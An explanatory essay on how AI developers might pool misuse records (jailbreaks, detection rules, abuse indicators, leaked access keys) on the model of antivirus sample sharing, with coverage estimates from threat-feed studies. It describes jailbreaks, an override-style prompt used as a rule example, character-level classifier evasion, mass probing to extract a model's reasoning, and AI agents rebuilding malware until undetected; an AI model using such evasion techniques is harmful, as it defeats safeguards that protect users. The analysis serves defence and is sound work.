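# What AI developers can learn from how antivirus companies share malware samples

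## What antivirus companies exchange, and what AI developers could

Antivirus software checks the files on a computer for malicious programs and blocks the ones it finds. Dozens of companies compete to sell it, but their researchers have shared copies of malicious files with each other since the early 1990s. The main channel today is VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have some 70 antivirus products scan it.

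AI developers, the companies that train and serve general-purpose AI models, hold similar private records. People use these models to write scam messages, build malware or look for weapons instructions, and each developer collects prompts that got past its safeguards, details of the accounts it banned and notes on how the abusers worked. Someone banned by one developer can open an account with another the same day. Developers could pool their records much as antivirus companies pool files, but whether that would work depends partly on how similar the records are to those files.

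### The path of one malicious file

A malware sample is a copy of a malicious or suspicious file kept for analysis. One sample, a program for Macs, reached VirusTotal on 18 October 2025. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) gives the sample's history. When a victim runs the program, it fetches a script from a remote server, executes it and sends data from the victim's machine back to the same server.

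VirusTotal starts with the file's hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. The Mac program's hash is a 64-character string beginning 9adef73a, and changing a single byte of the program would produce a completely different string. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), VirusTotal checks the hash against those of the files it already holds, and forwards the file to the antivirus companies' scanning engines only if it finds no match.

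The engines often disagree about a file. VirusTotal reports how many flagged it, such as "34 of 72 engines", and leaves users to interpret the count. The count for the Mac program was zero. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of Android apps with labels derived from such counts, gives the rule of thumb that one or two detections may be a mistake, while eight or more make it far more likely that the file is malicious.

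It is unusual but not rare for malware to get no detections. Engines rely heavily on signatures, which are stored patterns they match against a file to recognise a known threat. A signature for the Mac program could be as simple as the address of the server it contacts. New malware often resembles old malware closely enough to match an existing signature. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, Van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) examined a year of the service's reports and found that 47% of new files in the final month were flagged by at least one engine on first sight. Over the year, 600,000 files started with no detections and later had four or more, with a median delay of seven days.

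The delay is shorter because the other companies get to see the file. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that scanning partners receive one another's results and use them to improve their own products, and that partners and paying customers can retrieve the file itself. A person or an automated system then has to write a signature. Quintero and colleagues estimate that human analysts take apart fewer than 1% of new files, so automated systems do most of this work.

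The companies that eventually detected the Mac program did not publish how they did it, but VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) shows analysts doing the same work on another file, an Excel spreadsheet that 18 of 76 engines had flagged. Sandboxes (isolated machines that record what a file does when opened) had logged the spreadsheet starting a chain of Windows programs, the last of which tried to steal the passwords saved in the victim's browser. The analysts wrote a rule to match part of that chain in YARA, a widely used language for describing malicious files. The rule also matched other spreadsheets from the same wave of attacks even though each had a different hash, which is the main advantage of a signature over a list of known hashes.

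Signatures can also match too much. A false positive is a harmless file, request or user that a detector flags as harmful. In the same exercise, the analysts drafted a rule to find malware posing as either of two Windows system programs. They tried it on 43 clean files and got 19 matches, so they removed the part about one of the two programs. An antivirus company that skipped this test would have shipped the faulty rule to every customer.

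Once a company is satisfied with a signature, it sends the signature out in an update. VirusTotal loads new signatures as companies distribute them, so its count roughly records when customers gained protection. Three engines flagged the Mac program nine days after the upload, and eleven did the next day, 28 October. That jump looks more like companies responding to one another's detections than eight laboratories finishing independent work on the same day, though the counts alone can't prove it. The counts probably also understate customers' protection, because some products have detection features that don't run inside VirusTotal.

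Sharing samples also helps companies correct mistakes. Of the 9,981 new Apple programs that VirusTotal received on 18 October, 67 were flagged by at least one antivirus engine, and 30 of those were false positives from Microsoft's engine. Quintero and colleagues reported them, and Microsoft corrected its signatures by the end of the month.

### From private swaps to a public service

None of this existed when researchers started trading viruses. In December 1990 a few of them formed CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organization. In *CARO*, Skulason (1994), a founding member, describes a club with no fees or charter. Members joined as individuals and kept their place if they changed employers. At meetings, one member would bring a portable server and the rest would bring laptops and cables; everyone uploaded what they had and downloaded what they lacked. By 1994 there were nearly 30 members,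 any of whom could veto an applicant. Skulason defended the veto by arguing that members regularly gave each other material that could do damage in the wrong hands. Some of their employers' marketing departments disliked the arrangement.

The members needed actual files because descriptions were unreliable. Different scanners gave the same name to different viruses, and Bontchev, another early CARO member, points out that two people discussing a virus by name can't be sure they mean the same program unless both have a copy. Samples mattered even more once virus writers produced polymorphic viruses, which rewrite parts of themselves with each infection, because a researcher with only one copy can't tell which parts stay constant. Network Computing's *Early Days On The Antivirus Front* says CARO proved its worth when these viruses appeared.

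Some of the same people contributed to the WildList, a register of viruses found infecting users' machines rather than just held in collections. Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher, started it in July 1993. To add a virus, a participant had to have received a sample from an incident and identified it. The February 1995 issue, preserved in Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (1995), names 16 participants, including people from IBM, Symantec, the Russian firm where Eugene Kaspersky then worked, and a university, as well as one hobbyist. Wells had moved from Symantec to IBM since the previous summer and had taken the list with him.

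The WildList, a monthly list that one person compiled, could not keep up. The antivirus company Kaspersky notes that as the volume of malware grew, a new program could spread widely before the list recorded it.

VirusTotal opened on 1 June 2004 as a side project of a small Spanish security firm. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) describes the trade its founders offered. Users sent in suspicious files and got back the verdicts of many scanners, and the antivirus companies that supplied the scanners got new samples. Personal trust mattered much less under this arrangement, because a company no longer had to know or like whoever had found a file. SecurityWeek's *Book Review* of a memoir by Bernardo Quintero, who had the original idea, mentions that some companies objected to data sharing early on. It also recounts how Trend Micro, a large antivirus company, withdrew its engine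 and later asked to come back.

By 2016, VirusTotal was receiving about 1.2 million files a day and running them through some 60 engines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*. That year, it began requiring companies that used other vendors' verdicts to contribute an engine of their own. In late 2025, it was receiving more than two million files a day and using over 70 engines, according to Quintero and colleagues. Many of those files are harmless or already known. Van Liebergen and colleagues measured the flow at the end of 2021 and found that about a million files a day were new to VirusTotal, and that roughly half of those were flagged by no engine on arrival.

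### Why competitors took part

The WildList for February 1995 records 197 viruses. Only Michelangelo appears in all 16 participants' reports, while 91 viruses, nearly half, each appear in just one participant's. Many of these were probably regional outbreaks, since the participants worked in countries from Argentina to Japan. But viruses travelled on floppy disks, so a company had good reason to want a copy of a virus before it reached its customers.

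Thirty years of growth did not give any one company a complete view. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal's files with records from tens of millions of Windows machines running a large security company's product. Of the VirusTotal files flagged by at least one engine, 1.8% also appeared on those machines. Of those flagged by at least four engines, 1.2% did. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the comparison matched hashes and so counted slightly different copies of the same malware as unrelated. A company can often detect a file it has never seen because it has a signature for related malware. But none of the ten most common Windows malware families on VirusTotal was among the ten most widespread on customers' machines.

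The other reason has to do with what customers paid for. CRN's *Early Days On The Antivirus Front* says that a VB100 rating, which the magazine Virus Bulletin awarded to products that passed its tests, virtually guaranteed commercial success. The test concerned viruses that researchers had found in circulation, so a company gained little from keeping a rare sample to itself but could lose the award by missing a common virus. Products also competed on how few false alarms they raised, how little they slowed the computer down and how well they caught threats without any signature. A rival that received a sample still had to do the rest of the work itself. This explanation is more an inference from how the market worked than something anyone measured, but it fits the fact that companies gave away samples for years and still had separate products to sell.

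The companies did not share everything. The security company in van Liebergen and colleagues' comparison had flagged 11.9 million malicious files that did not appear in VirusTotal's feed that year. The researchers looked up a random million of them and found that 89% had never been submitted to VirusTotal. Even in an industry that has shared samples for decades, a large company may contribute only a fraction of what it finds. It may withhold some files deliberately and leave others unshared because there are so many. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the company's systems alone detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025.

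### The path of a misuse case

AI developers start the equivalent work from an account, whereas antivirus companies start from a file. Three kinds of record and tool matter most.

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, a model might refuse a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent but give them when the user rewords the request. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful, such as an answer that starts to list the steps of a chemical synthesis. An abuse indicator is a trace that links activity to a known abuser, such as a payment card already used to pay for two banned accounts.

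Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* outlines how the company handles a case: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. It describes these steps in general terms. To make them concrete, suppose a fraudster uses a model to write fake invoices and the emails that go with them, and uses a jailbreak to get around the model's refusals.

The developer may notice the fraudster when its own detection tools flag a run of near-identical emails. It may also get a tip from outside; Anthropic lists intelligence partners and open sources among its starting points. Another developer that had caught the same fraudster a week earlier could also send a warning, which might let this developer act a week sooner.

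Investigators then read the conversations to work out what the person was doing and how. They obtain the text of the jailbreak and abuse indicators that link several accounts. Where the evidence allows, they also try to identify who is behind the accounts. Another developer could have the evidence they lack, such as the same card under a different name.

Next the developer bans the accounts, which ends the fraud only on its own service. The abuse indicators are probably most useful to other developers then, and they lose value as soon as the fraudster changes cards and email addresses.

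The last internal step is to improve the defences by adding the jailbreak, and reworded versions of it, to the safety classifier's training examples. This is the closest equivalent to writing a signature, and it carries the same risk of false positives. A classifier that generalises too broadly from the examples will start blocking legitimate requests, such as an accountant's request for help with a training course on invoice fraud. At this point, the developer could share the jailbreak itself or only something derived from it, such as a classifier or a written description of the pattern. Antivirus researchers got around the problem of confidential files in a similar way. In a tribute printed in VirusTotal's *We Made It, Together* (2024), John Lambert of Microsoft credits YARA with letting defenders share the means of detection when they could not share the sample.

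The last step on Anthropic's list is sharing what it has learned, "when relevant", with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public. Rival developers could count as "partners", and six large developers have agreed to exchange threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. VirusTotal, by contrast, sends each file to every participating company as soon as it is uploaded, before anyone knows whether it is malicious, and the companies then judge it in parallel. A developer that shares only after it has investigated the activity, attributed it and banned the accounts will send out fewer mistakes, but its warnings will come later.

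### Where the comparison breaks down

A malware sample stays the same over time. Anyone with a suitable machine can run the Mac program from October 2025 again and watch it contact its server while the server is still running, and can still read the code after that. VirusTotal's analysts can test a rule they write today against files that arrived years ago. This lets dozens of companies check each other's verdicts without trusting each other much.

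Unlike a malware file, a jailbreak depends on a particular model and its safeguards, and the model's owner keeps changing both. It may not work every time even on the same version, because models usually generate their answers with some randomness. A developer that receives a jailbreak from another can learn something useful about its own model by trying it there, but the test won't show whether the original report was accurate. Only the developer that sent the report can check that, and only if it has kept the old version running. If a model's owner has published it for download, though, anyone can keep an old copy and repeat the test, much as with a file.

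Developers may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Antivirus companies disagree about borderline cases too. In Quintero and colleagues' October test, ClamAV, a free antivirus engine, flagged three of the Apple programs that did nothing malicious, because its policy is to flag software from certain unofficial app stores. For most malware, though, the code is enough to show that it's harmful. A request to a chat model for help with a computer exploit might come from a criminal, a student or a security tester, and the text alone is often not enough to tell which. Developers set their own rules for such cases, so a record that one of them marks as abuse may describe something another permits.

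Privacy is the difference that will probably cause the most trouble. Most malware samples are programs that a stranger wrote and sent to many people, so sharing one usually reveals little about the victim. The evidence in an AI misuse case is often a conversation that a user believed was private, and if the investigators are wrong, that user is an innocent customer. Antivirus companies face a milder form of this problem with documents. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a separate service for files that customers can't share with other companies, and van Liebergen and colleagues suspect that contributors hold back harmless files partly because these are more likely to contain private data.

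Some evidence of AI misuse comes as ordinary files, and the existing exchange already works for these. In February 2026 VirusTotal began to analyse "skills", packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an AI agent. Within days it had analysed more than 3,000 and found hundreds with malicious traits, according to a post on the blog that also published VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026). People publish these packages for anyone to install, so sharing them doesn't expose anyone's conversations.

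An experimental plugin that VirusTotal presents on that blog scans the files an agent handles. By default it sends only the hashes of instruction files, so that private prompts stay on the user's machine. But a hash lookup finds only exact copies, and a jailbreak with one word changed has a new hash. An exchange that shared only hashes of prompts would therefore protect users well but catch very few abusers. Sharing whole conversations would catch many more but protect users poorly. Anyone who sets up an exchange between AI developers has to decide what they should share, with whom, and on what terms.

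## Choosing what to share: prompts, account traces and model artifacts

After closing a misuse case, a developer could share the full text of a jailbreak, a description of the technique, labelled examples for training a classifier, or abuse indicators such as payment details. It could also share model-specific artifacts, which are traces that tie activity to one model, such as an access key found inside a piece of malware. The most detailed records tend to be the most useful to both defenders and attackers, so sharing everything with everyone would be a mistake.

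### What a recipient can do with each record

The full text of a jailbreak is the easiest record to act on. A recipient can try it on its own models the same day and, if it works, train a classifier on it. The jailbreak stops working on the original model once the developer fixes the weakness, but it may work elsewhere for much longer, especially on old copies of downloadable models. A rival can also learn from the text where the sender's safeguards failed, and the text may include details the user pasted in, such as a customer's name.

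A description of the technique stays useful longer, because attackers often keep an idea when they change the wording. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the technology company Cisco that turns techniques into training data. Staff write a small program for each new technique, and the system applies it to a stock of harmful requests. A recipient with similar tools could produce many training examples from a one-paragraph description, but the description would have to be specific enough that it would be close to a set of instructions for the attack.

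In a labelled set, each prompt is marked harmful or harmless, which saves the recipient from labelling it. The harmless examples help train a classifier not to flag similar prompts. The labels follow the sender's rules, so a recipient that permits more security testing would have to change some of them. The data probably stays useful for months, until attackers move to techniques it doesn't cover. Prompts from real customers can contain personal details, and the full set shows fairly well what the sender's classifier has learned to recognise.

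Abuse indicators let a recipient search its own accounts immediately, but they become outdated fastest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that copied Claude's answers on a huge scale to train other models. Anthropic attributes the operation to the Chinese technology firm Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The accounts had used virtual payment cards and disposable email addresses, which cost little to replace.

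Indicators can also point to the wrong person. In another of Anthropic's cases, a politically motivated hacker used stolen access keys to run a month-long campaign and blended the traffic with the key owners' own. A rival that received the owners' account details as abuse indicators might have banned the victims. Account details are also often personal data, so privacy law restricts who may send them.

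Model-specific artifacts usually reveal less about ordinary users, because the attacker has already sent them to strangers in a file. An access key is most useful to the developer that issued it, which can look up the account, see how it was used and cancel the key. Anyone else can only report the key or abuse it. Once the key is cancelled, an attacker can't use it, but a prompt in the same file is still good evidence years later.

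### Hashes, rules and classifiers

A recipient then has to find activity that matches the record. The simplest method is to compare hashes, but changing one byte of a file defeats it. Every byte affects the whole hash, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a nearly identical file from an unrelated one. A malware author can change one letter of an error message that never appears on screen, and the program will work as before but have a new hash.

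Prompts are even easier to change than malware, because someone rewording a request only has to preserve its meaning and doesn't have to keep a program running. The threat-intelligence software firm dogesec gives the example of a rule that looks for one exact sentence asking a model to drop its instructions and list customer records. Any paraphrase defeats the rule. A detector can ignore spacing and capital letters when comparing prompts, but that won't help with synonyms or a translation into French. Jailbreaks are probably somewhat harder to reword than ordinary requests, since some depend on particular phrasing.

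Matching exact text is still a good way to catch abusers who automate their work. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, some influence operations reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Alibaba's operation, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, added the same prompt to each request. A hash of the whole request would miss these because the rest of the text varies. A search for one long passage from the repeated text would find them, at least until the operators noticed and changed the text.

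Analysts can do this kind of search with pattern rules. In YARA, the rule language VirusTotal's analysts used on the malicious spreadsheet, an analyst lists pieces of text or code and states which combinations count as a match. Swanda and colleagues apply YARA to prompts. They write a rule for a new attack, run it against their stored prompts to see what else it would block, and release it to customers in stages. They find that such rules suit attacks built from a template, and that the rules' effects are easy to predict and reverse.

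NOVA, an open-source tool by the security researcher Thomas Roccia, uses rules laid out like YARA's and adds two tests of meaning. According to NOVA's documentation, a rule can combine keywords, a sentence to compare with the prompt, and a question for a language model to answer. To compare the sentence with the prompt, software converts each into a list of numbers. The lists are close together when the meanings are similar, and the rule sets how close they must be.

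dogesec argues that NOVA rules keep working when attackers rephrase, but this depends on how the author combines the tests. One rule in dogesec's demonstration is for prompts that request code for controlling a computer remotely. It requires the word "socket", a programming term for the end of a network connection, as well as a match on meaning. A prompt that asked for the same code without using that word would get through. The author could drop the keywords, but then the software would have to run the slower tests on every prompt, and it would probably flag more harmless ones. Recipients may also need the same comparison software as the author, because a threshold that works well with one model can be too strict or too loose with another.

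Learned classifiers are usually best at catching reworded attacks, but they take the longest to update. Retraining can change a classifier's answers on prompts unrelated to the new attack, so Swanda and colleagues at Cisco test each new version for days or weeks before customers depend on it. Meanwhile, they use a rule to catch the attack. Classifiers can also miss attacks that have been altered slightly. They cite an experiment in which changing individual characters got attacks past many prominent products, with success rates of up to 100%.

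This suggests members should send a rule and training examples together. The recipient could test and deploy the rule within a day or so, then train on the examples over the following weeks.

### Formats for passing records on

Each member's software must also be able to read the others' records. Many security companies use STIX, a standard format that splits a threat report into linked parts, such as a file, a suspected attacker and a pattern to search for. dogesec wrote a program that converts records from PromptIntel, Roccia's database of adversarial prompts, into STIX. One converted record, about a prompt that someone used to get code for remote control, contains the prompt, a NOVA rule, the submitter's name and the hashes of six malware files, with links between them.

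STIX has no standard way to represent prompts, so dogesec defined its own. A recipient whose software doesn't support that addition, or can't run NOVA rules, would receive the record but couldn't use it automatically. Filigran's connector between PromptIntel and the threat-intelligence platform OpenCTI guards against this by importing each prompt as an exact-match pattern and adding the NOVA rule where one exists.

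Records in a common format can still have inconsistent contents. The record that dogesec converted gives the threat's severity as medium in one field and high inside the rule. No user had rated the record, so its average rating was zero, and dogesec's program copies that number into the confidence field. Software that receives the record could treat it as one that nobody trusts, when it is only unrated.

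MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives developers common names for types of attack. According to a page in CIRCL's vulnerability database, the February 2026 version has 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques, each with its own number. If two developers both write AML.T0054, they know they both mean a jailbreak, but they can't tell from the number whether they have seen the same one. Early antivirus researchers had this problem with virus names and got around it by exchanging samples.

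### What malware repositories already hold

AI developers can find some of this evidence without waiting for a new exchange. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found a good deal of it in VirusTotal. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro start from a weakness in malware that calls a commercial AI model while it runs. Such malware tends to have its access key and prompts written directly into the file, where a search can find them.

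API keys are easy to find because parts of them are always the same. Anthropic's keys begin with a standard prefix, according to Red Hot Cyber's *First malware with integrated GPT-4 discovered* (2025). OpenAI's contain a recognisable encoded string. Delamotte's *LLM Malware In the Wild* (2025) reports that the team wrote one YARA rule to match both companies' keys. Its year-long search of VirusTotal found more than 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless and contained keys that had leaked, according to Paganini's *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (2025).

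In a second search, the researchers looked for the prompts. They extracted text from the files, picked out passages structured like prompts, and had a small language model judge whether each had a malicious purpose. They found tools they hadn't known about, including MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal contains the address of an OpenAI service that the company retired in early November 2023, so someone probably wrote it before then. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

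The keys are probably the most valuable part of these results for an AI developer. Paganini notes that such malware is fragile because it depends on keys that the issuer can revoke. The issuer can also see what else the account has done. A developer that pays for VirusTotal's service could repeat the search for its own keys without an agreement with any rival.

Other traces are harder to use. Arctic Wolf, another security company, counted 22,331 files between February 2025 and February 2026 that matched its rules for AI-related malware, and about 7% of them contained model access keys. Many of the rules detect signs that a model wrote the code, such as tutorial-style comments, emoji, or the citation markers that the Chinese model DeepSeek inserts when it searches the web. These signs may show which model the malware's author used, but they don't identify an account that the model's developer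 could ban.

A file in a repository is also weak evidence of an attack. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' machines, though the records of those machines stop in June 2025. Researchers had written many of the others as demonstrations, and companies had uploaded some to test their own defences. An AI trace can even be a disguise. The internet infrastructure and security company Akamai analysed malware that sent its traffic to an address styled like an AI model's interface, and concluded that the address was camouflage.

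### What public threat reports leave out

Several developers publish reports on misuse, and Anthropic's have become much more detailed since early 2025. Its report for March 2025 covered four cases, including a commercial service that ran more than 100 social media bots and a beginner who built malware. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), a post preserved by the AI Incident Database, Roccia praised the report but pointed out that it didn't give analysts network addresses, account details, the bots' profiles, code samples or the prompts themselves. Roccia then used AI models to help guess the prompts and wrote NOVA rules to match the guesses. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether those rules would have caught the original prompts.

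Anthropic shared some technical details with a smaller audience. After an extortion case it disclosed in August 2025, the company built a classifier to detect similar activity and gave technical indicators to the authorities, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

The September 2026 report lists network addresses, web domains, Telegram identifiers and the names of phone apps. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, describes these indicators as a file that security teams can load directly into their tools, and notes that Anthropic released no full logs or conversations. These indicators mostly help companies defend their own networks. A rival developer looking for the same people among its customers would probably get more from payment patterns, sign-up details and prompts. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic mentions the virtual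 cards and disposable email addresses but gives no card or email details that another developer could search for.

Public reports are also slow. One of the addresses belonged to a network of fake dating apps, and Anthropic had observed it in April, five months before publication. The people behind the apps had used other developers' models for some of the work, and Anthropic shared its findings with those developers directly. An exchange would handle this kind of case routinely, ideally within hours.

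Summaries of behaviour stay useful for longer. Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, with a summary of each account's activity. Investigators can learn what to look for from such work, but someone has to turn the findings into rules before a machine can act on them.

### How attackers could use the pool

Developers have a good reason to leave details out of public reports, because attackers read them too. A private pool that members contribute to and draw on could also help attackers if they found a way to query it. Malware authors have long used multi-scanners such as VirusTotal to check whether anyone detects their latest version. But VirusTotal passes their files to the antivirus companies, so some criminals prefer private scanners that promise not to share them.

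AI helps attackers change their malware faster after it is detected. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If a product had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A new signature might then protect customers for only a short time, even if antivirus companies shared it quickly.

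Attackers test models in a similar way. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's private reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger operation. Anthropic could see this because the requests passed through its own service. If members of an exchange all held copies of a shared classifier, an attacker who obtained one could test it in the same way without being observed. A lookup service run by the exchange would be safer, since the exchange could log queries, limit their number and investigate anyone who submitted a long run of near-identical prompts. But members would then have to send it their users' prompts, which would seriously compromise those users' privacy.

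A leak of the whole pool of shared jailbreaks would be worse than a leak of a malware collection. Antivirus products already detect much of what a malware collection would contain, and a thief would often need to set up new servers before using the programs. A leaked jailbreak can be pasted straight into a chat window. It would work until each developer had fixed its own model, and it might work permanently on downloadable models. Every member that keeps a full copy of the pool adds more employees and servers through which it could leak.

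Access tiers reduce this risk by sending the most dangerous records to the fewest people. VirusTotal, for example, shows verdicts to everyone but restricts downloads. Many security teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. In an AI exchange, all members could receive descriptions, detection rules and short-lived indicators, while full jailbreaks could go only to an outside body with a small staff. Some material should stay with the developer that collected it.

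### One case, field by field

To see how the tiers would work, suppose the invented fraudster from the previous section, who used a jailbreak to produce fake invoices, also attached a program to them. The program contained two access keys, one from the developer that caught the fraud and one from a rival. The record kept by the developer that caught the fraud might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Goes to |
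|---|---|---|
| Case and dates | F-0231, active 12 October to 3 November 2026 | Rivals and outside body |
| Behaviour | Fake invoices and follow-up emails to small firms | Rivals and outside body |
| Technique | AML.T0054, with a two-sentence description | Rivals and outside body |
| Detection rule | NOVA rule that matched 3 of 50,000 harmless prompts | Rivals and outside body |
| Harmless examples | 200 ordinary requests about invoices, written by staff | Rivals and outside body |
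| Jailbreak | Full text and 200 reworded versions | Outside body |
| Payment card | Coded card number, to delete after 30 days | Rivals |
| Network addresses | Four, with times last seen, to delete after 14 days | Rivals |
| Malware file | The attached program, with the access keys blanked out, and the original's hash | Rivals and outside body |
| Rival's access key | Found in the program, possibly stolen | The rival that issued it |
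| Own access key | Found in the program, cancelled on 3 November | Nobody |
| Conversations | 2,300 requests, including victims' names | Nobody |
| Classifier scores | Score for each request, and the score that triggers a block | Nobody |

The outside body would test the jailbreak on the members' models and send the text only to the developers whose models it worked on. This adds a step and makes the outside body an attractive target for thieves, so that body should delete the text once those developers have fixed the problem. The other rivals would still have the rule and the description, and could use them to write their own training examples, though they would be less certain that the examples resemble the real attack.

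Sharing payment card numbers requires more care than the table shows. Ordinary hashes would let rivals compare cards without exchanging the numbers, and exact matching works well because a card number can't be paraphrased. But there are few enough possible card numbers that a thief who stole the hashes could hash every number and look for matches. Members could add a secret key to the calculation, which would protect the numbers from outsiders who stole the records without the key, but not from a dishonest member, who would have it.

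The developer keeps its classifier scores private because they would show an attacker how much a prompt has to change to get past the classifier. It also withholds the conversations, because they contain the victims' names and because the account holder might be innocent, for example if a criminal had taken over the account. But without the conversations, a rival can't directly check the accusation before it bans an account that used the same card.

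## Estimating how much a shared record protects another developer

Every shared record takes work to prepare and check, and adds to the risk of a leak. A recipient benefits only if the record helps it block abuse it would otherwise have missed. How often that happens depends mostly on how much the members' observations overlap and how often a record from one model is useful for another. The large AI developers don't appear to have published either number, so anyone estimating the benefit has to start from assumptions and check them against evidence from similar settings.

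### A calculation with five developers

Suppose five developers each notice 40% of the attack patterns that people use against their models in a given month, independently of each other. Rewordings of the same technique count as one pattern. Each developer then misses a given pattern with probability 0.6, and all five miss it with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. If every record is useful to every member, pooling them raises each member's coverage from 40% to about 92%. Most of the gain comes from the first few members. Two developers would reach 64% and three would reach 78%, while a sixth would add only about three points.

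If half of the patterns that threaten a developer work only on its own model, its rivals have no useful records of them. Its coverage of those patterns stays at 40%, its coverage of the rest is 92%, and its overall coverage is about 66%. Coverage is higher if each rival's record instead has an independent 50% chance of being useful. Each rival then has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of supplying a useful record of any given pattern, and a member that missed the pattern gets four such chances. Its coverage is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8⁴, or about 75%. The true figure is probably between these two estimates, since some jailbreaks exploit a weakness that many models share and others exploit a quirk of one model.

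The independence assumption overstates how much the pool would contain. Developers read the same forums and research papers, so they will tend to notice the same popular jailbreaks and miss the same careful attackers. Suppose half of all patterns are common and half are rare, and each developer notices 70% of the common ones but only 10% of the rare ones. Each still notices 40% overall, but the pool would contain nearly all of the common patterns and only 41% of the rare ones, or about 70% of all patterns.

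| What each developer notices | Share of its patterns that a given rival also has | Pooled coverage if every record is useful | Pooled coverage if half the patterns carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of all patterns, independently | 40% | 92% | 66% |
| 70% of common patterns, 10% of rare ones | 63% | 70% | 55% |
| 80% of common patterns, no rare ones | 80% | 50% | 45% |

In the last row, pooling adds only five to ten points, because a pool can't contain what nobody noticed. The second column is the one that developers could measure most easily, by comparing their records. (The calculation also counts every pattern equally, although a few patterns may account for most of the attempts or most of the harm.)

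### What the overlap between threat feeds suggests

Security companies have sold and swapped lists of suspicious network addresses, web domains and file hashes for many years, and researchers have measured how much these lists, called threat feeds, overlap. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) collected 47 feeds of network addresses and eight of file hashes over nearly eight months from December 2017. Their sources included public blocklists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a platform where hundreds of companies share data.

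The feeds overlapped very little. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses that tried to guess passwords and over 97% for the other four categories, which included spam and malware servers. The largest feed of file hashes, from ThreatExchange, had about 944,000 entries, almost none of which appeared in the other seven hash feeds. Data from 2016 gave similar results for the address feeds.

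Each feed contains much that the others lack, which is a reason to buy more of them, but it may also mean that each catches only a tiny part of the threats. If two feeds sample the same threats independently, the share of one feed's entries that the other also lists estimates the other's coverage. (Ecologists count fish in a lake this way, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next.) An overlap of 3% would then mean that each feed covers about 3% of the threats. Combining five such feeds would raise coverage to about 14%, which still leaves out most threats.

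Li and colleagues could check coverage of internet scanning directly, using a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. A computer that contacts many of these in quick succession is almost certainly scanning. The telescope picked up 20.7 million scanners in three months, and all the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of them. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, coverage was only around 10%. But 85% of the addresses in the feeds also appeared in the telescope's data. So most entries were genuine, and the feeds had little in common mainly because they missed so many scanners.

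In other cases it's harder to tell whether a unique entry is valuable or wrong. When Li and colleagues looked up a sample of the ThreatExchange hashes on VirusTotal, about half belonged to files that VirusTotal held but no engine flagged. Some of those could be harmless files that a member reported by mistake, or threats aimed at Facebook's users, such as malicious browser extensions, which antivirus companies had less reason to look for. Li and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. If they are right, the feeds specialise in different threats, and pooling is worth more than the fish-counting estimate suggests.

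*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) reduced this ambiguity by comparing two vendors that claimed to track the same attackers. Both were among the most expensive in a market where the leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 hacking groups that both tracked between 2013 and 2018, the average overlap was 2.5% for file hashes, 2.8% for network addresses and 4.0% for web domains. Specialisation is a weaker explanation for the low overlap here, and Bouwman and colleagues take the result as a sign of serious gaps in coverage.

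They also found that when both vendors listed the same item, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average. Only 44 items appeared in both feeds, so the exact delay is uncertain, but it suggests a benefit that the coverage calculation leaves out. A shared record may save the recipient weeks of exposure even if the recipient would eventually have found the same thing.

The benefits may also be very uneven. Across all the attackers the two vendors covered in the second half of 2018, 13% of the smaller feed's entries were also in the larger feed, and 1.3% of the larger feed's entries were also in the smaller. If the feeds were independent samples, the larger vendor covered about 13% of the threats and the smaller about 1.3%, or about 14% together. A swap would have given the smaller vendor a lot and the larger one almost nothing. An AI developer with many more users than its rivals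 could well be in the larger vendor's position.

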